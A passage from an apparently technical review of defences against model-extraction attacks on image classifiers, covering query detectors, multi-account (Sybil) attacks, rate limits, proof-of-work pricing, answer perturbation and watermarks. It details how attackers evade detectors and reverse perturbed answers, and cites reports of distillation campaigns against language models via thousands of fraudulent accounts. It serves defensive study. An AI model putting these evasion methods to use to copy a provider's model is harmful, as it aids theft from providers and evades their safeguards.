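An attacker may also alter images to get them past a filter. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on detecting small alterations. Suppose a detector accepts a genuine image and classifies it correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within a distance ε. Then one can use it to build a classifier that correctly classifies every altered version within ε/2, without the option to reject.

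If the detector accepts an altered image, the classifier returns the detector's answer. If not, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for that image. The search must succeed because the original image, which the detector accepts, is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's answer for it must be correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but the construction needs no extra training data.

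The result is useful for checking claims about detectors. One paper reported 75% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector against alterations of size 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best classifier known in 2021 had 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them.

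The 99% detection rate for traffic signs is consistent with Tramèr's result. The theorem concerns small changes to genuine images, and a picture of a lorry differs from one of a retina by much more than that. Shafran and colleagues, who apply the theorem to model extraction, also point out that it requires knowledge of the correct labels, which a filter doesn't need if it only checks whether an image belongs to the domain.

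The theorem does apply to attackers who start with a few domain images and alter them to make more queries, as in the last row of the SAME results. A filter that passed every genuine image and caught every slightly altered one would give a highly robust classifier, so any claim to have built such a filter deserves suspicion.

Tramèr's criticism of the tests applies to all four filters above, because the experiments used attacks that did not alter their queries to get past the filter. Kariyappa and Qureshi discuss attackers who know about their defence, and they test a simple change in how the attacker uses the answers, but they don't test queries designed to raise the victim's confidence. The published detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the filters would detect an adaptive attacker, one who knows which filter is in use and adjusts to it.

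### What false alarms cost honest customers

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% matters if attacks are rare. Suppose the retinal grader receives 100,000 images, 100 of them from an attacker and the rest from clinics. A filter that catches 99% of attack queries and flags 1% of genuine images will flag 99 of the attacker's images and 999 of the clinics', so about ten out of every eleven false answers would go to clinics.

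The real false-positive rate would probably be higher than 1%, because the "genuine" images in these experiments came from the same datasets as the victims' training images, and clinics' photographs vary more than that. In the SAME experiment on handwritten digits, the attack queries were also handwritten digits, but from another collection, and the filter flagged 95% of them. It would have treated an honest customer with digits from that collection as an attacker.

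Another problem with a confidence threshold is that a model can be unsure about an ordinary image. The retinal grader gives the patient in the earlier example a 70% probability of "moderate". With a threshold of 0.9, Adaptive Misinformation would treat this photograph as an attack and return a false grade. Clinics may most need the grader's help with difficult cases like this one.

The provider could refuse to answer flagged queries, which is safer for patients than a false grade. But attackers could then discard the refused images and train only on true answers. Keeping the top grade and distorting only the probabilities, as Yang and colleagues do, also protects patients, but it gives attackers a correct hard label for every query.

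## Can monitoring accounts or raising the price of queries stop extraction?

A provider usually knows which account sent each query, so it can make a poor filter useful by counting flags per account. Xie and colleagues' filter flagged 44% of genuine CIFAR-10 images when it was set to catch 95% of CIFAR-100 photographs. Over 50 queries, an honest account would therefore collect about 22 flags and an attacker's account 47 or 48. If the flags are independent, the standard deviations are about 3.5 and 1.5, so a provider who closed accounts with 38 or more flags would almost never close an honest account or miss an attacker's.

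The bound on single-image filters extends to this case. As before, P is the distribution of customers' images and Q that of the attacker's. For any rule that judges an account by k independent images,

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P^k,Q^k)\;\le\;k\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where P^k and Q^k are the distributions of whole batches of k images. If the attacker's images differ from the customers', the middle term rises towards 1 as k grows. If they have the same distribution, it stays at zero however long the provider watches. An attacker whose images differ only slightly can also keep k small by using more accounts. If TV(P, Q) is 0.01 and each account sends five images, no rule can flag the attacker's accounts more than 5 percentage points more often than honest ones.

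### Distances between one account's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a detector that later papers still use as a standard of comparison. It ignores what the images show and looks only at how far apart they are. For each new image x, PRADA takes the class c that the victim predicts and finds the nearest earlier image from the same account in that class:

$$d_{\min}(x)=\min_{y\in G_c}\lVert x-y\rVert_2$$

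G_c is the set of earlier images that PRADA has stored for class c. To save memory, PRADA leaves out images very close to ones already in the set.

The distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, is close to normally distributed. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances among a customer's images to be roughly normal too. Once an account has sent about 100 images, PRADA discards extreme distances and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest. The test produces a number W between 0 and 1, and a lower W means the distances look less like a sample from a normal distribution. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ.

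An attacker's altered images tend to fail this test because the attacker controls how far each one moves from its original. In an attack by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker starts with a few domain images and moves every pixel up or down by the same amount. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the step is 0.1, an altered handwritten digit with 784 pixels lies about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its original. Many of the distances then cluster around one value. PRADA detected this attack after 120 queries, only 20 of which were altered images. At the same threshold, it raised no false alarms, even for simulated customers who sent digits from a different collection. The SAME filter would have treated such customers as attackers.

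Natural photographs don't produce such a pile-up of distances. An attacker who picks ImageNet photographs at random doesn't arrange the distances any more than a customer does, and PRADA can't detect that the pictures show lorries instead of digits. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in *FDINET*. The table shows the share of 500-query batches that PRADA flagged in their tests. Each range covers two attacks, and the photographs came from other collections on the same subject as the victim's training data.

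| Victim's task | Altered domain images | Photographs from another collection | Generated images | Honest batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 28–39% | 19–30% | 36% |
| Traffic signs | 97% | 0–1% | 1–16% | 9% |
| Faces | 100% | 1–3% | 5–9% | 6% |
| Skin lesions | 98% | 26–28% | 23–34% | 1% |

On CIFAR-10, PRADA flagged honest batches about as often as batches of photographs from an attacker. (One of the six CIFAR-10 comparisons lists no false alarms, but the other five all give 36%.)

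Customers' images can also be related. A self-driving car approaching a road sign may send 30 pictures of it, which lie close together but far from the pictures of the next sign. A threshold strict enough to catch every attack in the original paper raised many false alarms on such sequences of traffic-sign images. A looser threshold missed an attack whose larger steps happened to produce normal-looking distances. Eye clinics that photograph each patient several times might cause the same problem.

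An adaptive attacker can add dummy queries to make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes 3 to 10 dummy queries for every useful one. In one attack on a digit classifier, 1,600 useful queries would need 14,274 dummies. The true number may be higher, because they calculated the distances the attacker would need but didn't make images with those distances, and several simple ways of making such images failed.

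### Comparing queries with training images

FDINet, the detector that Yao and colleagues propose, also uses the victim's features. The provider first chooses training images that the victim classifies with high confidence, 100 per class for CIFAR-10, to serve as anchors. When the victim assigns a query x to class c, FDINet measures how far the query's features lie from those of each anchor x_{c,j} at five layers of the network:

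$$I_j^{\,l}=\lVert F^l(x)-F^l(x_{c,j})\rVert_2$$

F^l(x) stands for the features at layer l. A CIFAR-10 query produces 500 distances. A small network uses these distances to decide whether the query looks like part of an attack, and the provider averages its decisions over 50 or 500 queries from the account. With 500 queries, FDINet detected 80% to 100% of the batches from each of six attacks and flagged no batches from honest users.

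Yao and colleagues gave the small network an advantage that a real provider would lack. For three of the four tasks, they trained it on different images from the same collection that the photograph-based attacks used. They did not do this for faces, and FDINet still caught 93% of the photograph batches there. But in the skin-lesion test, the attacker's photographs showed real skin lesions from another source, so FDINet would probably also have flagged an honest dermatologist with similar photographs.

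Yao and colleagues also tested an attacker who alters each photograph until a public network extracts features from it like those of a training image. This requires a few of the victim's training images. With batches of 50 queries, detection of Knockoff Nets against the CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 80% to as little as 32%.

An attacker can also get past FDINet by mixing genuine domain images into a batch until it passes. This raised the total number of queries to between 2.5 and 5.8 times the original, depending on the attack and the task. In the CIFAR-10 case that needed the fewest added images, the attacker added 77,732 genuine images to 50,000 others. But an attacker with that many genuine images could get a better copy by querying with those alone, so the figures overstate how much FDINet hinders an attacker with domain data. An attacker without domain data can't use this method.

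### Detecting a search

The images that *DiMEx* generates with Stable Diffusion look natural, so a detector has to find something else that sets them apart. *DiMEx* proposes to look at their order. The attack chooses each set of images based on earlier answers, and its queries may therefore move through the victim's features in a steady direction. Let h_t be the features of query t and v_t = h_t − h_{t−1} the step from the previous query. The detector averages the cosine of the angle between successive steps over the last k queries:

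$$S=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{v_{t-j}\cdot v_{t-j+1}}{\lVert v_{t-j}\rVert\,\lVert v_{t-j+1}\rVert}$$

A high value suggests a search. The provider also trains several small models on different parts of the training data and flags a query if too few of them agree with the victim, since these models often disagree on images near the victim's class boundaries.

The table shows the results for DiMEx attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

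| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost by honest users | Time per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1 points | 45.1 ms |
| Agreement of small models | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 13.8 ms |
| Direction of successive queries | 41.2% | 0.5 points | 12.9 ms |
| Both | 21.6% | 1.4 points | 14.2 ms |

It is unclear what counts as success, because 84.9% matches none of the paper's agreement figures for DiMEx on CIFAR-10. The drop to 21.6% is still large, and it comes with little harm to honest users.

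The paper predicts that S will be close to 0 for honest traffic. For independent images, S should be nearer −0.5, because h_t appears in two successive steps with opposite signs. If the features have total variance σ², the expected product of two successive steps is −σ², while the expected squared length of each step is 2σ². Independent queries should therefore be easier to tell from a search than the paper's prediction implies. A customer who sends the frames of an ultrasound video in order may be harder to tell from a search, because those frames may also drift steadily in one direction.

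The experiment did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could run several searches at once and interleave their queries, or shuffle each batch before sending it. An attacker with public photographs may not need to run a search. For example, Zhu and colleagues' E3 chooses all its photographs before the first query, so it can send them in random order.

### Attackers with many accounts

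All these detectors need enough of the attack to come from one account. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can defeat PRADA by spreading queries across them, which is called a Sybil attack. PRADA starts testing after about 100 queries from an account, so an attacker with 100,000 ImageNet photographs would need about 1,000 accounts to avoid every test. DFME, which uses 20 million queries, would need about 200,000 accounts. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker, who had domain images and needed only 250 queries, would need three.

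*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of splitting queries across accounts on a CIFAR-10 classifier. PRADA detected 84% of the queries from *MAZE* and 83% of those from DisGUIDE when one account sent all 200, but none when 100 accounts shared them. It could not have detected any in the second case, because each account sent only two queries. The single-account rates are much higher than those Yao and colleagues found for generated images, but the two groups used different attacks and victim models, so PRADA's performance against generators in general is still uncertain.

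FDINet links accounts by comparing their feature distances with a t-test, a statistical test for a difference between averages. If the test finds no significant difference between two suspicious accounts, FDINet treats them as partners. It was more than 91% accurate in a simulation of 100 accounts, 2 to 20 of which worked together. But each account sent 50,000 queries, enough to carry out a photograph-based attack alone, and an attacker with 20 accounts would have no reason to send so many from each. With only a few queries per account, a t-test often finds no difference even between unrelated accounts, so FDINet could wrongly link them. It already had trouble telling Knockoff Nets from another attack that used the same photographs.

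Schwarzer and colleagues found that splitting the queries among 100 accounts hardly changed FDINet's results, but those results were already poor. FDINet flagged 53% of honest queries and only about half of those from *MAZE*. However, the researchers scored queries individually, while FDINet normally averages over at least 50. Their own defence, which filters single images, caught at least 96.5% of the generated queries regardless of how many accounts sent them. But it also flagged 17% of honest queries, and they did not test it against photographs.

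Reports from 2026 describe attackers using accounts on this scale, though against language models rather than vision models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had sent more than 16 million requests to its language model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 requests per account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about such campaigns. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that language models process, since at least late 2024. The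 targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Moonshot's requests covered computer vision among other skills, but these reports don't describe anyone copying an image classifier.

Anthropic traced the campaigns partly through information that PRADA and FDINet don't use, such as internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still under way. A vision provider could collect the same information, which might reveal more than the images do, but it wouldn't help much against a chain of clinics that extracts a model through its own legitimate account. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting image generators, adds that attackers can slow down their queries or take them from public sources to look more like ordinary users. It describes account monitoring as useful for finding abuse but insufficient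 as the main protection.

### Honest customers can learn as much as thieves

A provider might measure how much could be learned from each account's queries instead of looking for suspicious behaviour. Extraction Monitor, an earlier method, does this by training a copy on each account's queries and checking how often it agrees with the victim. In tests by Yao and colleagues, honest accounts scored high, while those running DFME scored very low. This makes sense because customers send domain images, which are the best material for training a copy. The monitor correctly measured how much the customers could have learned, but that doesn't show whether they intended to train a model.

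Whatever the method, if honest customers may send enough domain images to train a good copy, an attacker who behaves like them can do the same. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, cites a broader argument by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that any reasonably accurate model must leak information that makes extraction possible. The argument doesn't establish how many queries extraction takes, and the provider can still try to make those queries slow or expensive.

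### Rate limits and the price of a new account

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send in a given time. At 1,000 queries a day, a single account would need 100 days to send 100,000 photographs and about 55 years to send DFME's 20 million images. With 100 accounts, these times fall to one day and 200 days. With 24,000 accounts, the number in Anthropic's report, the data-free attack would take less than a day. The limit would not affect an attacker who needs only 250 queries, but it might stop a large screening programme from using the service normally.

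Raising the price per query has a similar weakness, since the break-even prices worked out earlier are lowest for attackers without domain data and honest customers pay the increase too. A provider can aim the cost better by making new accounts expensive, for instance through identity checks or a deposit. Suppose each query costs p, opening an account costs the attacker c, and the provider closes the account after k attack queries. An attack with Q queries then costs about

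$$Q\left(p+\frac{c}{k}\right).$$

If a new account costs c = $10 and lasts k = 100 queries before the detector catches the attacker, accounts add 10 cents to the cost of each attack query. This adds $10,000 for 100,000 photographs and $2 million for DFME, but only $30 for the attacker who makes 250 queries and needs three accounts. An honest clinic pays $10 once. Monitoring can be worthwhile even if the attacker always returns with a new account, because a better detector lowers k and raises the cost of every query. The $10,000 is more than people would charge to label CIFAR-10, but far less than it might cost to collect a rare medical dataset.

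### Making customers compute for their answers

A provider can also make customers spend computing time on each query. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) propose that customers solve a puzzle before they receive the victim model's answer. The puzzle uses a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length string of bits. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer has to find an ending for it that makes the hash of the whole string start with b zeros. The best known method is trial and error, which takes 2^b attempts on average. The server can check the solution with a single calculation.

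The difficulty depends on how much the account seems to have learned. To estimate this, the provider splits its training data among many models, called teachers, and lets them vote on each query. For CIFAR-10, there were 50 teachers. If n_i teachers vote for class i and i* is the winning class, the estimate rises with

$$q=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\ne i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right),$$

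where σ is the amount of random noise added to the votes and erfc is a function that falls towards zero as its input grows. When nearly all the teachers agree, q is almost zero. They usually agree on domain images and are more likely to disagree on others. The system adds up the account's costs, subtracts what an honest customer would have accumulated after the same number of queries, and makes the puzzle exponentially harder as the difference x grows. The required time is a^x, with a = 1.0075 in the experiments.

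The table shows the total time for querying a CIFAR-10 classifier, with and without the puzzles, and the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

| Queries | Number | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain images, honest customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Domain images, with MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
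| CIFAR-100 photographs | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Generated images (DFME) | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The honest customer waited 23% longer, and Dziedzic and colleagues chose the settings so that such customers would never wait more than twice as long as before. The attackers with CIFAR-100 photographs needed more than 160 times as long. But the attacker who made the best copy also had domain images and waited only 31 seconds longer. The puzzles reinforce data restriction by slowing attackers who use outside images, but they barely delay those who have domain images.

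Even for outsiders, the added cost is small. At 5 cents an hour for one processor core, 24 hours of work cost $1.20 and 34 days cost about $41. Neither amount would matter much to a serious thief. The provider could make the puzzles much harder, but that would also raise the cost for honest customers whose images differ from the training data. Dziedzic and colleagues modelled the honest customer as someone who sends random images from the same distribution as the training data, but a clinic's difficult cases or pictures from a new camera may well make the teachers disagree and so lead to harder puzzles.

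They also tested attackers who knew about the puzzles. One attacker sent the images its own copy was most certain about, which kept the estimated cost low but made the copy less accurate in most cases. Another had domain images and knew the exact cost of each, but gained almost nothing by choosing among them because they all cost about the same.

Attackers with many accounts are a bigger threat to this defence, because the difficulty grows exponentially with what a single account has accumulated. Suppose an attack would require a^x = 10,000 seconds of work on one account. If the attacker splits it evenly among four accounts, each requires only 10,000^(1/4) = 10 seconds, or 40 seconds in total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty separately for each query when attackers use several accounts, so that splitting the attack would save no time, but they leave this version for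 future work. It would also stop using an account's history, so an unusual photograph from an honest clinic would require as much work as the same photograph from an attacker.

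## Does altering the model's answers prevent copying, or only make copies traceable?

A provider can also change the answers it gives every user, so spreading queries over many accounts doesn't help an attacker. The simplest change is to return less information, such as the top class without probabilities.

### Returning only the top class

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* compared copies trained on soft labels with copies trained on hard labels for five victims, using ImageNet photographs as queries. Tang and colleagues made the same comparison in 2024 with other networks and 50,000 public photographs. The last column shows the results when their attacker sent several altered versions of each photograph and averaged the hard labels.

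| Victim's task | Classes | Soft → hard, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* | Soft → hard, Tang and colleagues | Hard labels, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of object (Caltech) | 256 | 68.5% → 41.9% | 83.0% → 72.5% | 75.8% |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% → 18.0% | 71.3% → 49.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | not tested | 66.0% → 55.5% | 61.2% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% → 91.6% | not tested | not tested |
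| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% → 53.6% | 87.3% → 83.5% | 86.2% |
| Retinal images | 5 | 59.3% → 54.7% | not tested | not tested |

Returning only hard labels hinders the attacker most when there are many classes. Going from 10 classes to 256 raises the maximum information in a hard label from 3.3 bits to only 8, but it raises the number of independent probabilities in a soft label from 9 to 255.

The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic-sign copy lost less than a point with 43 classes and the older CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points with 10. Four of the five older soft-label results are also lower than those in the same paper's main experiment, where the bird copy reached 70.9% and the CIFAR-10 copy 88.2%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 88.2% and 53.6% compared earlier therefore come from different experiments, so Tang and colleagues' smaller losses are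 probably a better guide.

Averaging helps the attacker because the model may label some versions of an image near a class boundary "sparrow" and others "finch". The share of each answer then serves as a rough probability. This requires several queries per photograph.

Milder restrictions offer little protection. When Tang and colleagues rounded every probability to one decimal place, the best Caltech copy still reached 81.8%. Returning only hard labels also does little to stop attackers who have domain data, because they gain little from soft labels.

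Hard labels also withhold information from honest customers. A clinic would see "moderate" without learning that the grader assigned "mild" a 20% probability. Customers also couldn't use a low top probability as a warning that the model doesn't recognise an image.

### Altering the probabilities

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, proposed returning probabilities that mislead a copy during training. The authors had also devised Knockoff Nets. Their defence mixes the true answer f(x) with a false one, η, which puts all the probability on a single class:

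$$y'=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\eta$$

A copy learns by moving its parameters in the direction that brings its output closer to each answer. The provider chooses the η that would turn this direction as far as possible from the correct one:

$$\max_{\eta}\;\left\lVert \frac{G^{\top}\eta}{\lVert G^{\top}\eta\rVert}-\frac{G^{\top}f(x)}{\lVert G^{\top}f(x)\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

Row k of the matrix G is the direction of change in the copy's parameters that raises the log probability of class k fastest. The provider tries each class in turn. It can't see the copy, so it calculates G from a network of its own. A network with random, untrained weights worked best.

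The provider then makes α as large as a budget ε allows, where ε limits the sum of the changes to all the probabilities. This sum can't exceed 2. Suppose the true answer is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), η is (0, 0, 1) and ε is 0.9. The true answer and η differ by 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.8, so α is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 and the API returns

$$0.5\,(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)+0.5\,(0,\,0,\,1)=(0.30,\,0.15,\,0.55).$$

The top class has changed from the first to the third. If the true answer were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the same budget would give about (0.53, 0.01, 0.46), and the top class would stay the same. A good model is confident about most domain images, so honest customers usually still get the right class. Customers with difficult images are the most likely to get a wrong one.

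Against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries, the defence cut the accuracy of a copied bird classifier from 65.1% to 41.9%, while accuracy for honest users fell by 2 points. For handwritten digits, the copy's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, and accuracy for honest users fell by less than a point.

Even so, the altered answers do not make the copy learn the opposite of what it should. Orekondy and colleagues measured how much the altered answers changed the direction of the copy's training steps on CIFAR-10, using the copy's actual parameters to choose η. With ε = 1, the average angle was 24.9 degrees (cosine 0.91), so most of each step still points the right way. The average exceeded 90 degrees only with ε = 2, which would ruin the service for customers.

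### What remains if the top class stays the same

A provider that can't accept wrong top classes can require the altered answer y′ to keep the original top class. But then the attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the top class alone. When Orekondy and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the copy recovered nearly all of its accuracy. Every defence that preserves the top class has the same limit, because the attacker can always read that class from the answers.

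When the defence could change the top class, the attacker's best response among those tested was still to discard the probabilities. Even then, the copy was 9 points less accurate than one made without the defence. The defence provides this protection by giving wrong answers, some of which will go to honest customers.

### How attackers estimate the original answers

An attacker who knows the rule may be able to reverse it. Suppose the attacker receives (0.30, 0.15, 0.55) and knows that ε is 0.9. The returned answer lies on the straight line between the true answer and the false answer η, so η must differ from the true answer by 0.9 more than it differs from the returned one. If η were the first class, it would differ from the true answer by 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3, and if it were the second, by 1.7 + 0.9 = 2.6. Both are impossible, because two lists of probabilities can differ by at most 2. So η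 must be the third class, which differs from the true answer by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and α is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. The attacker can then solve the mixing rule for f(x) and recover the true answer, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), exactly.

In practice, η also depends on the provider's network, and several original answers may produce the same altered answer. In the D-DAE attack, the attacker therefore learns the reversal from examples by training small models, applying the defence to their outputs, and training another network to turn the altered outputs back into the originals. Tang and colleagues instead propose building a table of possible original answers and their altered versions. The attacker looks up all the originals that could have produced an altered answer and takes their average, which has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate.

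Without any defence, the Caltech copy reached 83.0% accuracy. Prediction Poisoning reduced this to 66.2%, but D-DAE raised it back to 80.2%, and the table raised it to 82.8%. The table also overcame Adaptive Misinformation, which gives false answers only to unusual queries, and the Caltech copy again reached 82.8%.

But the table's results are a worst case for the provider. To keep the table small, Tang and colleagues filled it with answers close to the true ones, which a real attacker wouldn't know. D-DAE doesn't have this advantage, and against Prediction Poisoning it raised the bird copy only from 49.9% to 60.9%, compared with 71.2% for the table.

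Random noise is easier to remove than a deliberate alteration. If a provider adds new noise to every answer, an attacker can send the same image m times and average the results, which divides the size of the noise by √m. Noise of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01 after 100 repeats. Training on many similar images has a similar effect, even without repeats. When Orekondy and colleagues chose η at random, the defence worked poorly. An effective alteration has to depend on the query and stay the same each time that query is repeated.

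### Giving different images the same answer

ModelGuard-S, a defence by Tang and colleagues, returns the same answer for many images, so an attacker cannot recover the original answers exactly. The provider keeps a list of earlier answers for each top class. For a new query, it returns the first answer on the list for that class that differs from the original answer by no more than ε. If there is none, it returns the original answer and adds it to the list.

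Suppose (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is on the list and ε is 1. Images whose true answers are (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) may both receive it, and the attacker can't tell them apart. For N queries and C classes, every method of recovery has an expected squared error of at least

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde Y-Y\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{NC}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\mid \hat Y)\right),$$

where Y contains the true answers, Ŷ the returned ones and Ỹ the attacker's estimates. The conditional entropy h measures how uncertain Y remains once Ŷ is known. The more varied the true answers that share a returned answer, the larger the unavoidable error.

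The provider has to use the first suitable answer on the list instead of the nearest. Otherwise, an answer added to the list later could change the response to a repeated image, and the change would reveal roughly where the true answer lay. When Tang and colleagues tested the nearest-answer version by sending 50,000 images twice, between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, and the attacker's estimates of those answers improved.

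The table shows the most accurate copy from any of the attacks they tried. None of these defences changed the top class.

| Victim's task | No defence | Prediction Poisoning | Hard labels only | ModelGuard-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech | 83.0% | 82.8% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 200 bird species | 71.3% | 71.2% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 87.2% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

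ModelGuard-S protects about as well as hard labels. Unlike hard labels, it still gives customers approximate probabilities, which they can use to recognise unfamiliar images fairly well. On CIFAR-10, neither method lowers the attacker's score by more than 3 points.

### Answers that reverse the copy's training

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tracks how much of each class a customer's queries have covered. It places the model's features for each query on a two-dimensional map, where each class has a circle around its centre. Each new query inside a circle covers a small part of it. The system answers these queries truthfully until the covered share passes a threshold, then starts to falsify answers for that class. For queries outside the circles, it distorts the probabilities but keeps the top class.

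The falsified answers aim to reverse the copy's training. Let s be the copy's current output and y the true answer. With cross-entropy as the loss, the gradient with respect to the copy's scores is s − y. If the provider returns 2s − y instead of y, the gradient becomes

$$s-(2s-y)=-(s-y),$$

which points in exactly the opposite direction. If the copy gives the right class 50% and the victim gives it 60%, the provider returns 40%, and the copy moves down instead of up. The provider estimates s by averaging small models trained on parts of its own data. When 2s − y contains negative numbers, it returns the valid list of probabilities closest to it in direction.

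| Victim's task | Copy without the defence | Copy trained directly on QUEEN's answers | Best copy from any attack | Honest users' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 10.0% | 84.2% | 92.7% → 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7% | 1.0% | 58.4% | 76.1% → 74.2% |
| 200 bird species | 80.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 82.4% → 80.7% |
| Caltech | 83.6% | 0.4% | 72.4% | 86.8% → 83.2% |

Altering the model's answers makes a copy useless if the attacker trains on them as given. If the attacker first estimates the original answers, the defence lowers the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about 3 points, and lowers accuracy for honest users by almost as much. On the bird and Caltech tasks, it lowers the copy's accuracy by about 11 points and accuracy for honest users by 2 to 4.

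Chen and colleagues report that QUEEN beats ModelGuard in most cases, but they compared it with ModelGuard-W, which Tang and colleagues had found easy to reverse, and not with ModelGuard-S. QUEEN also records queries by customer, so an attacker could split them among several accounts so that each account covers less of each class. Chen and colleagues suggest monitoring IP addresses to prevent this. Conversely, a busy clinic's ordinary photographs might eventually cover enough of a class to trigger false answers.

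### Defences that do not wait for unusual queries

*MISLEADER*, by Cheng and colleagues, replaces the victim with a model trained to be hard to copy. It makes no attempt to recognise attack queries, so it could in principle work where filters for unusual images fail. During training, the provider simulates an attacker who queries the new model d with cropped, distorted and recoloured versions of the provider's own images. The simulated copy g learns to match d, while d learns to stay close to the original model f and to be difficult for g to match:

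$$\min_{d}\,\max_{g}\;\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x}\,L\big(f(x),d(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,L\big(g(\tilde x),d(\tilde x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a training image, x̃ is an altered one, L measures how much two outputs differ, and λ is the weight given to protection. The provider trains three such models with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities. Cheng and colleagues found that a copy does best when it has the same architecture as the model it queries, but no single architecture can match all three.

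| Attack | CIFAR-10 copy, without → with MISLEADER | CIFAR-100 copy, without → with MISLEADER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated images, soft labels (DFME) | 87.4% → 40.7% | 58.7% → 15.3% |
| Generated images, hard labels | 84.7% → 71.0% | 72.6% → 55.8% |
| Knockoff Nets | 85.4% → 54.9% | 53.0% → 28.8% |

Honest users' accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.9% to 95.5%, probably because averaging several models usually improves predictions. A provider could probably have had a similar gain without the defence. The provider also has to run three models for every query.

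The hard-label results matter most, since an attacker who receives soft labels can always reduce them to hard ones. With hard labels, MISLEADER lowers the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 copy from about 87% to 71%, a much larger drop than ModelGuard-S achieved on the same task. But the two defences were tested against different attacks, and Cheng and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. Such an attacker might, for example, train an average of three architectures, as MISLEADER does.

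MISLEADER gives correct answers for about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, so, like any defence that preserves accuracy for honest customers, it can't stop an attacker from copying the model by sending domain images.

*D-ADD* takes the opposite view, that a provider has to identify attackers first. A defence that alters every customer's answers can make only small changes, and these do little against an attacker who keeps only the top class. *D-ADD* therefore gives suspicious accounts a random label, which leaves no correct class to extract.

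To identify suspicious accounts, the system stores the features of each account's most recent queries and groups them by predicted class. It also adjusts the features for any general shift in a customer's images, such as one that a new camera might cause. It then compares each group's mean and covariance with those of the training images in that class, and combines the differences into a score. The comparison needs no examples of attacks and no retraining of the victim model.

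This is a weaker assumption than requiring every attack query to be unusual. Some of a clinic's queries may look stranger than an attacker's, as long as the clinic's queries overall resemble the training data more closely. But the defense still works only if the attacker lacks good domain data, and a clinic that the system flags by mistake would receive random grades. An attacker who sends only a few queries from each account would also leave the system with little to compare.

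### Watermarks that identify a copy

Some owners may settle for proving that a copy came from their model. They can do this with a watermark, an unusual response that a copy learns from the original model and that an independently trained model would be unlikely to give. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* describes DAWN, a watermarking scheme that Szyller and colleagues proposed in 2019. The API occasionally returns a false prediction, and an attacker who trains on these predictions builds the watermark into the copy. If the attacker later offers the copy as a public service, the owner can query it and look for the same false predictions.

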